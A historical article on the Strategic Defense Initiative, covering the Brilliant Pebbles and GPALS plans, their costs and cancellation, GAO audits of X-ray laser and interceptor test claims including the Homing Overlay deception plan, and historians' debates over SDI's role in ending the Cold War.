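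GPALS combined ground-based interceptors in the United States with ground-based and ship-based defences for troops and allies overseas. About 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles would cover the whole world, attacking any missile that flew more than 600 kilometres. The Pentagon argued that only weapons in orbit could offer such coverage, because nobody could know where to put ground-based interceptors before a new enemy appeared. A GAO summary of SDIO's plans to 2005 puts the cost at $18.7 billion for the defence of the United States and $10.2 billion each for the orbiting layer and defences overseas. The summary labels these amounts as millions, evidently by mistake. Research would cost a further $33.9 billion and management $17.2 billion.

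Phase I could have served its purpose while letting thousands of warheads through. GPALS was designed for a far smaller attack, but it had to stop nearly every warhead because its purpose was to protect people. That aim was closer to Reagan's original promise than Phase I's had been. For a nine-in-ten chance that none of 200 warheads landed, a defence would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95%. With two independent layers, each would have to stop almost 98% of the warheads that reached it. GAO noted that near-perfect protection placed new demands on the sensors, interceptors and battle management.

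The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Cooper thought this strengthened the case for GPALS, since nobody could be sure who would control the missiles. But the collapse also removed the threat of a massive attack that had justified SDI's budget, and some senators thought the remaining danger was too small to justify rushing to deploy weapons in orbit. GAO's *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture* reported to Congress that changing missions and designs had forced costly redesigns and made the defence less likely to perform as expected.

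### The end of SDI and its cost

Congress accepted part of the plan. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 called for an initial site at Grand Forks, the former Safeguard site, with 100 ground-based interceptors by 1996 or as soon as the technology allowed. It also called for "robust funding" for research on Brilliant Pebbles but left them out of the first deployment. Members who wanted a defence quickly and members who wanted to keep the ABM Treaty could both vote for the act.

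The compromise soon broke down. On 9 April 1992 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused Cooper of spending so much on Pebbles that Grand Forks could not be ready in time. "Maybe it's the right priority but it's not the priority of Congress", he said. Cooper replied that he had followed the spending shares Congress set, and that the 1996 date had never really been possible. He then cut $2 billion from the plans for orbiting interceptors, which delayed Pebbles by 30 months. That autumn Congress reduced that year's funding for orbiting interceptors from $465 million to $300 million and made compliance with the treaty an explicit goal. In January 1993, before Bush left office, the Pentagon turned Pebbles from a weapon under development into a technology demonstration.

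President Bill Clinton's Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, cut the missile-defence request for 1994 from $6.4 billion to $3.8 billion and made defences against shorter-range missiles the first priority. On 13 May 1993 he announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. That December the new organisation ordered its contractors to stop work on Brilliant Pebbles. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994) attributes the decision mainly to Congress, which had cut the programme's 1994 budget from a requested $640 million to $35 million. But Aspin had already decided to spend only $75 million on it, so the administration and Congress were both winding the programme down.

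GAO put total spending at $30.4 billion for the fiscal years 1985 to 1993, including $1.7 billion for the Department of Energy. GAO did not state which year's dollars it used, and the total appears not to be adjusted for inflation. It excludes the $991 million budgeted for 1984.

| Purpose | Spending, 1985 to 1993 |
|---|---|
| Sensors | $7.9 billion |
| Interceptors | $7.4 billion |
| Directed-energy weapons | $5.2 billion |
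| Systems analysis and battle management | $5.0 billion |
| Survivability and other technologies | $2.9 billion |
| Department of Energy research | $1.7 billion |
| Construction and headquarters | $0.3 billion |

Brilliant Pebbles accounted for about $1.2 billion, or 4% of the total. Congress gave SDIO an average of 29% less than it requested, and GAO criticised the executive branch for continuing to plan as if Congress would provide the full amount. One result was that SDIO spent $600 million on Starlab, an experiment in aiming directed-energy weapons, and then cancelled it.

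### Failed or cancelled?

Supporters and critics still disagree about why none of this produced a working defence. Critics say that SDI could not do what it promised, which is true of the original shield. Supporters say that politicians cancelled it before anyone could find out whether it worked, which is true of the later, limited defence.

Technical limits better explain why Reagan's shield was never built. In 1986, when Reagan was still president and the Soviet Union was still the enemy, the Pentagon gave up on building the full shield as its first system. The lasers were not ready, and the military chiefs accepted a first system that would let some of the attack through. Congress slowed the research with budget cuts, but it did not cancel a shield that was ready to build. Even with full funding, SDIO had no design for the later phases that were supposed to make the defence thoroughly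 effective.

The Inspector General found that SDIO and the Air Force had managed the Brilliant Pebbles programme well, and that the decision to end it was no reflection on its management. Martin Marietta and TRW had largely kept to schedule and were due to flight-test their prototypes in 1994 and 1995, but the tests never took place. The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of such weapons in orbit, and many Democrats in Congress cared more about keeping the treaty than about finding out how well Pebbles worked. Nunn's main complaint in 1992 was about priorities and dates, so he did not need to show that Pebbles would fail, and the independent reviews offered little evidence that they would.

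Pebbles was cancelled for political reasons, but it had not been shown to work. None of the three flight tests of Livermore's early versions ended in an interception, though the first and third failed because of their launch rockets. Estimates of how well a whole fleet would perform came from computer simulations. GAO's *Estimates of Brilliant Pebbles' Effectiveness Are Based on Many Unproven Assumptions* (1992) notes that they assumed each interceptor would detect, track and hit its target as specified. Nobody had yet built and tested a complete interceptor. In 1987, SDIO's own reviewers had examined ten simulations, including some later used for Pebbles, and found none fully acceptable as a general evaluation tool.

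GAO compared this with a fatal airliner crash in Thailand in 1991. A Boeing 767 flight simulator had indicated that a pilot could keep control if an engine's thrust reverser opened in flight. Wind-tunnel tests showed that the software was wrong, and in the corrected simulator the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived. The 767 was in daily service, and its simulator was based on far more data than SDIO had for Pebbles.

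Cooper later claimed that, with full funding and no treaty, the first Pebbles could have been operating by 1996. He said 1,000 of them would have cost $11 billion in 1991 dollars, including launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement for each. That is $5.5 million for every Pebble built, or 55 times Wood's early price, though Wood's figure covered only manufacture. The 1996 date is harder to believe, because the contracts of May 1991, signed before Congress excluded Pebbles from the first deployment, scheduled the two companies to finish their prototypes in July 1995. SDIO would only then have chosen one of them for full engineering development.

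## Official claims about weapons and tests, and what auditors found, 1983 to 1994

Cooper's figures for Brilliant Pebbles were forecasts, and the programme ended before any flight could confirm or refute them. Other claims by SDI officials and scientists concerned past events, such as nuclear tests and interceptor flights, so Congress's auditors could compare them with records. They checked claims about the X-ray laser in 1988, seven interceptor flights in 1992 and an Army experiment called Homing Overlay in 1994. They found that there had been a secret plan to fake interceptions, but that the test at the centre of the scandal was genuine.

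### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser that Teller promoted to Reagan would have drawn power from a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. Radiation from the explosion would turn the rods into hot gas, and each would emit an intense beam of X-rays in the direction it had been pointing. This had to happen in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. If each rod pointed at a different missile, one bomb could in principle destroy many. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California worked on the idea for the Department of Energy and tested it in underground nuclear explosions.

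GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes a dispute at the laboratory over what Teller and Lowell Wood had told the government about this research. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the research, thought they were making "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" statements to the country's most senior officials. He resigned from that post in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance alleging that the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, had retaliated against him, and that October Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate.

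The dispute began with a letter Teller sent to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, on 22 December 1983. He wrote that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Livermore called agreement "quantitative" when results were close to what the computer models had predicted and "qualitative" when they were less close, but the auditors found no agreed figure separating the two.

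Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement" instead, and to add that many physics questions were still open and the laser was not ready for engineering. Batzel preferred that he not send it, explaining that Keyworth was a physicist and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist". Teller said the basic scientific question was whether anyone could make an X-ray laser at all. Once Livermore had answered that, he considered the rest engineering.

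Woodruff did reach Keyworth, sending him a memorandum in January 1984 and meeting him briefly in February. But he wrote in the memorandum that two of the three quantities were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which is at least as strong as Teller's phrase. He was more cautious about the third quantity and about the weapon, saying that nobody could judge the weapon's feasibility without more experiments. George Miller, who later took over Woodruff's job, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

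Teller made much larger claims a year later. On 28 December 1984 he wrote to Nitze and to Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, about Super-Excalibur, a new concept meant to be far brighter than the target for Livermore's original design, Excalibur. He told Nitze that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force, if the missiles were within its field of view. He told McFarlane that with moderate support and "considerable luck" Livermore might achieve the new design in principle within a few years. At the time, Super-Excalibur existed mainly as calculations. Experiments on some components had begun, but Livermore had not tried the concept in a nuclear test.

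Woodruff also drafted a letter to Nitze. He wrote that Livermore had neither the understanding nor the data to put numbers on such a weapon, and that developing anything close to it was "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He added that at current funding, even the original Excalibur would not reach its brightness target before the end of the century. An extra $150 million or so a year might allow it to reach the target sooner, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. Batzel did not want this letter sent either, because he thought Woodruff was bypassing the Department of Energy to ask Nitze for money. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for about two hours on 7 February 1985, 13 days before Nitze announced his criteria for deployment. He left no written record with Nitze, and he never presented his views to McFarlane.

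A year later a House committee asked Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the claim about the entire Soviet missile force. He said none did, and later told the auditors that none refuted it either.

### The measurements behind the claims

On 23 April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, on what the nuclear tests had achieved. Woodruff objected to Wood's figures for the laser's energy and efficiency. Wood had relied on test results that Livermore found to be wrong and corrected that summer. According to the programme's leader, the laboratory believed the higher figures at the time of the briefing.

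Most of the Livermore scientists GAO questioned thought Wood's energy figure was technically correct if one used the uncorrected results and measured the energy at the laser, not at the target. Both conditions matter for a weapon. The beam spreads, so its energy at the laser is a poor guide to the damage it can do at a distance. The efficiency figure likewise described a single beam, not a complete weapon. Some of these scientists said people could misunderstand Wood's statements, and neither Casey nor the agency's chief lawyer, who also attended, was a weapons physicist.

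The press had already reported that faulty instruments were giving inaccurate data, and members of Congress questioned the Department of Energy about it. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), a review of the department's answers, found that the department had reconfigured its test equipment but had not needed to delay its latest test. GAO recorded that the department told Congress there was "no controversy" over whether scientists had observed X-ray lasing, and that the research still had to determine what intensities the laser could reach. The answer was accurate as far as is known, and it shows that the successful tests had settled little.

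The auditors' main conclusion in 1988 was that most of the statements Woodruff disputed were similar to what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff himself, had told officials. In June 1982, for example, the programme's leader gave a White House panel a date for reaching Excalibur's brightness. By February 1983 that date had slipped by a few years, but it was still within the period that Teller later gave Nitze. Woodruff attended both presentations. Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and his colleagues also began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in their presentations, but gave no date for reaching it. In a draft circulated only inside the laboratory, Woodruff wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept".

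These findings show that Teller and Wood did not invent a programme that nobody else at Livermore recognised, but they do not show that the claims were true. GAO compared their claims with the managers' statements and did not try to determine whether either side was right. If the managers were also too optimistic, their statements would still match Teller and Wood's. The managers' dates for Excalibur also assumed budgets that never came. The auditors did not look for an official counterpart to Teller's most striking claim, that one desk-sized device might destroy the whole Soviet land-based force, because it concerned a possible use of something that was still mostly theory. The scientists they interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate.

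In 1989 Representative Pete Stark demanded that the auditors retract the report, which he called inaccurate, misleading and biased. They refused and stood by their conclusion, according to The Scientist.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Homing Overlay Experiment began before SDI. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in *The Eagle* by the Army's missile-defence historians, dates the experiment's task force to March 1977. The Army wanted to find out whether a non-nuclear interceptor could hit a warhead in space, which no one had yet done.

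Each of the four tests began with the launch of a mock warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, about 4,500 miles away. Radars at Kwajalein tracked the warhead, and about 20 minutes into its flight the Army launched the interceptor on a rocket made from two stages of a Minuteman missile. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computer pointed an infrared sensor towards where the target should appear, examined the objects in view, chose one and steered towards it. Just before impact, the interceptor unfolded a set of spokes 13 feet across so that it could hit a target its body would have missed. The interceptor weighed 2,600 pounds (about 1,180 kilograms), nearly 40 times as much as the Brilliant Pebbles vehicle that Livermore built for its 1992 flight.

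The first three interceptors missed, but on 10 June 1984 the fourth struck its target more than 100 nautical miles above the Pacific, at a combined speed of over four miles a second. Amoretta Hoeber, a senior Army official, said, "We tried to hit a bullet with a bullet and it worked". Data from radar and optical sensors on Kwajalein and from an instrumented aircraft showed that the target had been destroyed.

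Nine years later, in August 1993, the New York Times reported that the test had been a fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* summarises the accusation, which came from four unnamed former Reagan administration officials. They said that project staff had rigged the fourth test and faked other data as part of a programme to deceive the Soviet Union, and that the false information had also helped persuade Congress to spend more. One scientist said, "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions." The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* describes the alleged method, in which a radio beacon on the target guided an interceptor fitted with a receiver. Officials with first-hand knowledge of the tests denied this. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Aspin had ordered an investigation and that Weinberger,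 who had been Secretary of Defense in 1984, denied the allegation.

Senator David Pryor asked GAO, Congress's auditors, for a separate investigation. In July 1994 GAO reported that a deception plan had existed but had not affected the fourth test. The plan was to make a near miss look like a hit, to influence Soviet views of American missile defence and the arms-control talks. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) adds that the planners also hoped to affect Soviet spending on countermeasures. Staff put explosives on the target that were meant to go off even if the interceptor only passed nearby. The plan was in place for the first two flights, but both interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third flight and never told Congress about it.

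GAO found that the data from the fourth flight were consistent with a real collision and that the collision, not an explosive, had destroyed the target. The interceptor had guided itself with its own infrared sensor. The Eagle says that the target carried a radar beacon so that ground crews could track it for safety, and that the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon. Some of the deception equipment was still on board, though it did not interfere with the test. Its presence may explain why people who knew part of the story came to believe that the hit was fake.

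The auditors also found that the Army had made the target brighter in infrared light, so that the interceptor's sensor would be more likely to find it, and that the Pentagon had not told Congress. The newspaper accounts had not emphasised this. GAO considered the brightening reasonable, because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test. But Pryor told the New York Times that he still thought the changes to the target were part of a pattern of deception.

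Whether the change was reasonable depends on the purpose of the test. The infrared signal reaching a sensor weakens with the square of the distance, so a target that gives off twice as much infrared light can be detected about 41% farther away, and the interceptor has about 41% more time to correct its course. If the test was meant to show whether an interceptor could steer itself into a warhead at four miles a second, a brighter target was a sensible way to avoid wasting the last flight on a sensor problem. The fourth flight showed that an interceptor could do this. It was weaker evidence that the same sensor could find an ordinary warhead in time, and much weaker evidence that it could find one designed to be hard to detect. Members of Congress needed to know about the brighter target to distinguish between these claims.

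The Army's historians complained in 2007 that newspapers had given the accusation far more space than the auditors' conclusions. Their account of the investigation covers the beacon but leaves out the deception plan and the brighter target.

### The interceptor flights of 1990 to 1992

SDIO ran seven flight tests of hit-to-kill interceptors between 1990 and 1992 and claimed that five had succeeded. The tests included the first flights of Brilliant Pebbles.

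The first Brilliant Pebbles flight, on 25 August 1990, was meant to test only the first part of a Pebble's job, tracking a rocket while its motor was burning, and would not try to hit anything. A three-stage research rocket from Wallops Island in Virginia was to carry sensors, a computer and a steering system to an altitude of 124 miles. On the way up, the package would separate from the rocket, turn its sensors on the burning third stage and track it. A camera would photograph the stars so that the computer could work out which way the package was pointing. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* describes the flight in detail and gives SDIO's explanation of what went wrong.

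An explosive bolt on the rocket's protective nose cover fired too early. The cover bent, came away badly and, 81 seconds into the flight, tore out the equipment that sent data to the ground. An SDIO satellite overhead tracked the rocket's motor with an ultraviolet camera, the first time it had observed a rocket. But the flight gave almost no information about the Pebble's own sensors.

SDIO decided not to repeat the test because the fault lay outside the Pebble package and a successful second flight could meet the objectives of both. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left the programme with one fewer chance to find problems. GAO said the failure also caused a ten-month delay, but it was more worried about the order of the work. SDIO planned to pay contractors to improve the design before Livermore had finished the flights meant to show that the concept was technically feasible.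 Neither of the two later flights produced an interception.

In a September 1992 report, *Some Claims Overstated for Early Flight Tests of Interceptors*, the auditors compared the design of each of the seven tests with its results. They found that SDIO had "inaccurately described some results of four of the seven tests" (quoted in Environment Hawaii, *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman*, 1993). Aviation Week (1992) reported that SDI officials disputed most of the allegations.

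SDIO had described only two of the seven flights as less than successful, so at least two of the four inaccurate descriptions concerned flights it had called successes. Those flights did not necessarily fail, because an interceptor can hit its target even when officials exaggerate how it found the target or what else the flight proved. Environment Hawaii, a local newsletter critical of the programme, went further and wrote that SDIO had lied to Congress about at least one test. The title of the auditors' report and the sentence quoted above support a charge of overstatement but do not establish an intention to deceive.

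Earlier that year Cooper had broadly accepted the auditors' criticism of the Brilliant Pebbles simulations, which covered 40 imagined attacks. In his reply, printed in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, he wrote that simulations were normal at this stage of a programme and that engineers would change their assumptions as data came in. This was a fair defence of the method, but it made accurate descriptions of the flights even more important, because the flights were supposed to supply those data over a planned five years of testing.

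### Why the claims were hard to check

Most of the people who might have objected to the claims never saw them, because they were secret. Teller's letters contained classified information, so physicists outside the weapons laboratories could not read his predictions or respond to them. Inside Livermore, Batzel's decisions meant that Nitze received Teller's views in writing and Woodruff's only in conversation. George Dacey, one of two investigators whom the Department of Energy appointed in 1987, thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but admitted that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put his views in writing. Before the auditors could publish their findings, they had to replace the laser's performance figures and expected dates with vague phrases in brackets, so a reader in 1988 could learn that Teller expected Super-Excalibur "within a few years" but not the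 number of years.

The Homing Overlay plan had to be secret for a different reason, because a deception aimed at Moscow could work only if few people in Washington knew about it. Its managers also kept it secret from Congress, which was paying for the tests. The auditors' report came ten years after the successful flight and more than a year after Aspin had declared the Star Wars era over, too late to affect any decision about SDI's budget.

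Most of the early judgements also came from people with a stake in the work. Livermore's managers, who supplied the official estimates for the X-ray laser, needed money from Washington to continue it. SDIO described the results of its own flights while asking Congress to pay for more. The Department of Energy's two investigators were independent of the dispute, but both had led weapons laboratories, Dacey as president of Sandia and John Foster as director of Livermore, which he had helped found. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own, not as the laboratory's. Foster added that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled. GAO reported these conclusions without endorsing them. An official who does not feel misled may still have received wrong figures, as Casey did.

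Self-interest does not explain everything that people said. Woodruff's division would have gained from a larger budget, and he mentioned an extra $150 million a year in his unsent letter to Nitze, but he used the letter to argue that the weapon was further away than Teller thought. The Army's report of a hit in June 1984 was accurate, even though the Army had an obvious interest in reporting one.

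A looser standard of success made disappointing results easier to defend. Teller defined the scientific question as whether an X-ray laser could work at all, which let him treat the much harder question of its brightness as engineering. The Army had set out to demonstrate interceptions in four flights, and its historians later described the three misses as "not completely successful" because they had supplied 90% of the data required. SDIO moved the aims of the first Brilliant Pebbles flight to the second. Each position has some merit, since engineers do learn from failures and a laser must work before it can be bright. But if managers could decide afterwards what a flight had been for, almost any flight could count as a partial success, which made the claims difficult for Congress to judge. The auditors avoided this problem in 1992 by going back to the test designs, which SDIO had drawn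 up before it knew the results.

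## How historians have judged the programme

Historians have had to judge broad claims about SDI, including the claim that it helped to end the Cold War. Early accounts relied heavily on memoirs because most of the documents were still secret. Historians have since used papers from Moscow to settle some points, but not all.

### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

SDI's admirers usually argue either that the Soviet Union exhausted itself economically trying to keep up, or that Soviet leaders saw they would lose a race in advanced technology and made concessions to avoid it. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes more modestly in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he always felt the programme had played some part in ending the Cold War.

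The best evidence on the economic argument comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. Pavel Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct the Soviet response. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, D-20 for defences on the ground and SK-1000 for weapons in space. Most of their projects were older than Reagan's speech, although together the programmes looked like a Soviet SDI. SK-1000 included the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle, probably because the industry thought an anti-SDI label would protect their funding. Most of the projects never went beyond paper research.

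Podvig concludes that the Soviet response to SDI put no measurable extra strain on the country's economy. He acknowledges that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies on what engineers built and flew. That is good evidence against a ruinous expense, but it might not reveal a small one.

The most spectacular Soviet project was Skif, a satellite meant to attack other satellites with a laser. Work began in 1976, but by 1984 the designers still had no laser suitable for orbit. The 1985 decision required them to launch something the following year, so they built an 80-ton test craft called Skif-DM, or Polyus. It carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and targets to release and track. In February 1987 officials cancelled the tracking experiments, apparently because they would have undermined Moscow's campaign against weapons in space.

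Polyus took off on 15 May 1987 on the new Energiya rocket. The rocket worked, but the spacecraft was facing the wrong way when it fired its own engines, and it fell into the Pacific. Podvig blames a software error, while the historian Peter Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, blames a faulty sensor. By September all work on the next version had stopped. The missing laser supports the view that Soviet technology lagged, but the project ended because it had lost its political backing.

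Soviet planners were meanwhile turning to cheaper methods. On 14 October 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked for faster work on countermeasures, and the next summer it received a detailed programme. Many of the ideas were ones American physicists had been arguing about, such as faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings and spinning missiles. One design gave the heavy R-36M2 missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face eight targets long before the missile released its warheads. A related programme of anti-satellite weapons was expected to cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000.

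The second comparison is flattering because SK-1000 included a space station and a shuttle. The government never put the missile countermeasures into service, and nobody tested them against a working defence. The Soviet belief that SDI would be easy to defeat therefore rested on calculations, as did the American belief that Brilliant Pebbles would work. But the Soviet belief affected Soviet policy whether or not it was correct.

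Soviet leaders objected strongly to SDI, which is odd if countermeasures were so cheap. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, asked his advisers a year later, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Westwick argues that they feared an attack from space as well as a shield. A laser that could damage a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, with almost no warning. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon".

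Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier, calculating that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set a city on fire within minutes. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department in March 1986 that lasers were an inefficient way to start fires and useless against missile silos, though they could damage parked aircraft and blind people over wide areas. Westwick's example of a 25-megawatt laser shows why the physicists were unimpressed. Delivering a kilojoule to each square centimetre, it would cover only 2.5 square metres a second. Latter and Martinelli were more worried because paper and clothing take much less energy to ignite.

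The physicists advised that the United States could credibly say it had no plans to attack from orbit, but Gorbachev had already told Reagan that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions. Savranskaya (2025), reviewing a recent history of SDI, adds that older Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941. She also thinks Gorbachev knew how far behind his country was in computing and expected to lose an arms race in space. Fear of an attack from orbit was therefore only one of his reasons for opposing SDI.

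### Reykjavik and after

Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They discussed deep cuts in missiles and then, unexpectedly, agreed that they could eliminate all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory. Reagan refused, but promised to share the research results. According to Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative*, Gorbachev doubted that promise because the United States would not even share its technology for milk factories. They left without an agreement.

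Admirers of SDI see the Soviet offers as proof of its value in bargaining. Podvig found no sign in the documents that Moscow ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI. In his view, Soviet leaders already wanted the missile cuts but thought them unsafe without limits on American defences. On either reading, the United States gained nothing from SDI at Reykjavik, because Reagan would not give up any part of it in exchange.

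It is hard to say how much the United States would have lost by accepting Gorbachev's condition. The lasers needed years of laboratory work in any case, as the American Physical Society's panel found. The interceptors that the Pentagon was choosing that autumn would have needed tests in space much sooner, but the ABM Treaty already prohibited such tests. It is also uncertain whether the two governments would have carried out a plan to abolish nuclear weapons that their leaders had improvised over a weekend.

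In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one in Washington that December. Supporters can fairly say that Moscow, not Washington, gave way on this point. But Bateman finds that pressure from SDI was not a significant factor. Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race as part of his economic reforms, and his advisers had convinced him that countermeasures would work. The Soviet government did not adopt its programme of countermeasures until August, too late to explain the February decision, but earlier advice might explain it. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

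Some accounts credit Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile. He criticised the link between SDI and arms cuts at a Moscow forum that same month. Westwick thinks his influence has been exaggerated, because Soviet opposition to SDI continued for another two years. Moscow tied SDI to START, the treaty on long-range missiles, until September 1989. Bateman considers the dispute a large part of the reason Reagan left office without that treaty.

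The evidence is therefore against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union or forced it to disarm, but it supports the view that SDI delayed an agreement on the largest missiles. It is harder to rule out the weaker claim that SDI reminded Soviet leaders how far behind they were, though they had many other reasons to see this at the time.

The timing of the Soviet projects also weakens the critics' case. Podvig (2013) argues that SDI prompted the Soviet Union to start work on better missiles instead of persuading it that missiles were futile. His later article gives examples, including a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid interception, which Russia tested again in 2004 in response to newer American defences. But he also shows that most of the Soviet projects existed before SDI, so SDI cannot have caused much of the Soviet build-up, just as it cannot have caused much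 of the expense.

### Why a doubtful programme won support

The public had much more confidence in SDI than physicists did. In a January 1985 poll by CBS News and the New York Times, 62% of Americans said such a system could work and 23% said it could not. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* compares this with a 1986 poll in which two thirds of physicists thought SDI was unlikely to protect the population.

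In *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), the journalist Frances FitzGerald attributes the programme's appeal to politics and Reagan's beliefs. She writes that Reagan thought the United States could be made safe from attack again. The proposal also gave him a hopeful answer to the popular movement for a nuclear weapons freeze.

Donald Baucom, SDIO's historian, gives more weight to a military problem in *The Origins of SDI* (1992). Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos, and in late 1982 Congress refused to pay for the Pentagon's latest plan for basing the new MX missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff began to consider missile defence as a solution. This accounts well for the advice they gave Reagan in February 1983, but it does not explain why he then promised to protect people, since a threat to silos calls for a defence of silos. FitzGerald's account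 explains that promise better.

Aaron Bateman, a historian at George Washington University, looks instead at the military contest in space. *An Author Responds to a Review of His Book* (Bateman, 2024) summarises the argument of *Weapons in Space*, his history of SDI. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s, and their talks on limiting them failed. Reagan thought Moscow was seeking superiority in space. Bateman found that Reagan was nevertheless willing to bargain away American anti-satellite weapons until his advisers explained that a ban would also restrict interceptors in orbit, because the technologies were so similar.

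This helps to explain why the administration refused even limits that seemed to require no sacrifice. Some officials were interested in banning weapons that could strike the Earth from space. No such weapons existed, and they were exactly what Gorbachev said he feared. Weinberger objected that "we ought not to give up any flexibility now".

Bateman's critics say he leaves too much out. Savranskaya praises his archival work but notes that he does not judge how reliable the intelligence on Soviet space weapons was. Later evidence shows that most American estimates of the early 1980s exaggerated Soviet capabilities, so Reagan may have been reacting partly to a threat that did not exist. In *The Long, Sad History of Weapons in Space*, Cirincione (2024) complains that Bateman says little about technical failures, defence contracts or Congress. Cirincione, who investigated missile defence for a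 House committee, thinks the contracts are the main reason such programmes continue.

Contracts may explain why SDI was hard to stop, but they poorly explain why it started, because it brought very little new money at first. Bateman replied that his book explains SDI without defending it, and that it does cover the failed interceptor tests.

In *Arguments that Count*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies how experts assess technology, asks why some objections carried more authority than others. She attributes this to what she calls disciplinary repertoires, the rules and methods that a profession uses to analyse a new problem. In the 1950s the government's scientific advisers knew that missile defence would need fast computers. But they were mostly physicists and had no accepted way to estimate the risk that a computer system would fail, so they analysed radars and rockets instead.

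Programmers objected to missile defence in the 1960s, but officials could dismiss them as pessimists. By the 1980s, programmers had mathematical models, more academic standing and seats on Pentagon panels. Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?*, a report on one of Slayton's talks, notes that the software problem reached the front page of the New York Times only when Parnas resigned in 1985.

In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton finds that physicists debating SDI reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws, while computing specialists stayed divided between theory and practice. The main reports of the period fit this description. The physicists' panel could measure how far the lasers fell short, but Congress's analysts could not quantify the risk that the software would fail.

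Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, objects that Slayton uses only American sources and leaves out funding and lobbying. Slayton's theory also explains the critics better than it explains the programme. SDI's budget kept rising after 1985, by which time both kinds of objection were well known.

### Scientists take sides

In the summer of 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two young physicists at Cornell University, began collecting signatures from colleagues who promised not to take SDI money. Their petition merged with a similar one at the University of Illinois. The version that the American Physical Society reproduces calls SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", and the signers pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

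By 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to reject SDI, including majorities in 59 physics departments. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that 42 of the 56 professors and senior researchers in physics at Princeton signed. Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* puts the share who signed in the country's top 20 physics departments at 57%.

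The pledge was meant to deny SDI the prestige of the universities. David Mermin of Cornell told Physics Today that Congress would see every application for funds as a scientific endorsement of Reagan's "dangerous fantasy". Some applicants intended no such endorsement. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. The organisers did not expect to deprive SDI of talent. Lieutenant Colonel Worden of SDIO pointed out that very little of its work was basic research, and about 3,000 researchers had responded to its university programme in 1985.

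Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, disliked SDI's goals but opposed the academic boycott of the programme. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, published in The Scientist, he argued that colleagues should judge each other's research on its merits and not pressure one another over which causes were just. Such pressure is a reasonable worry, especially for a graduate student in a department where most of the professors had signed on to the boycott.

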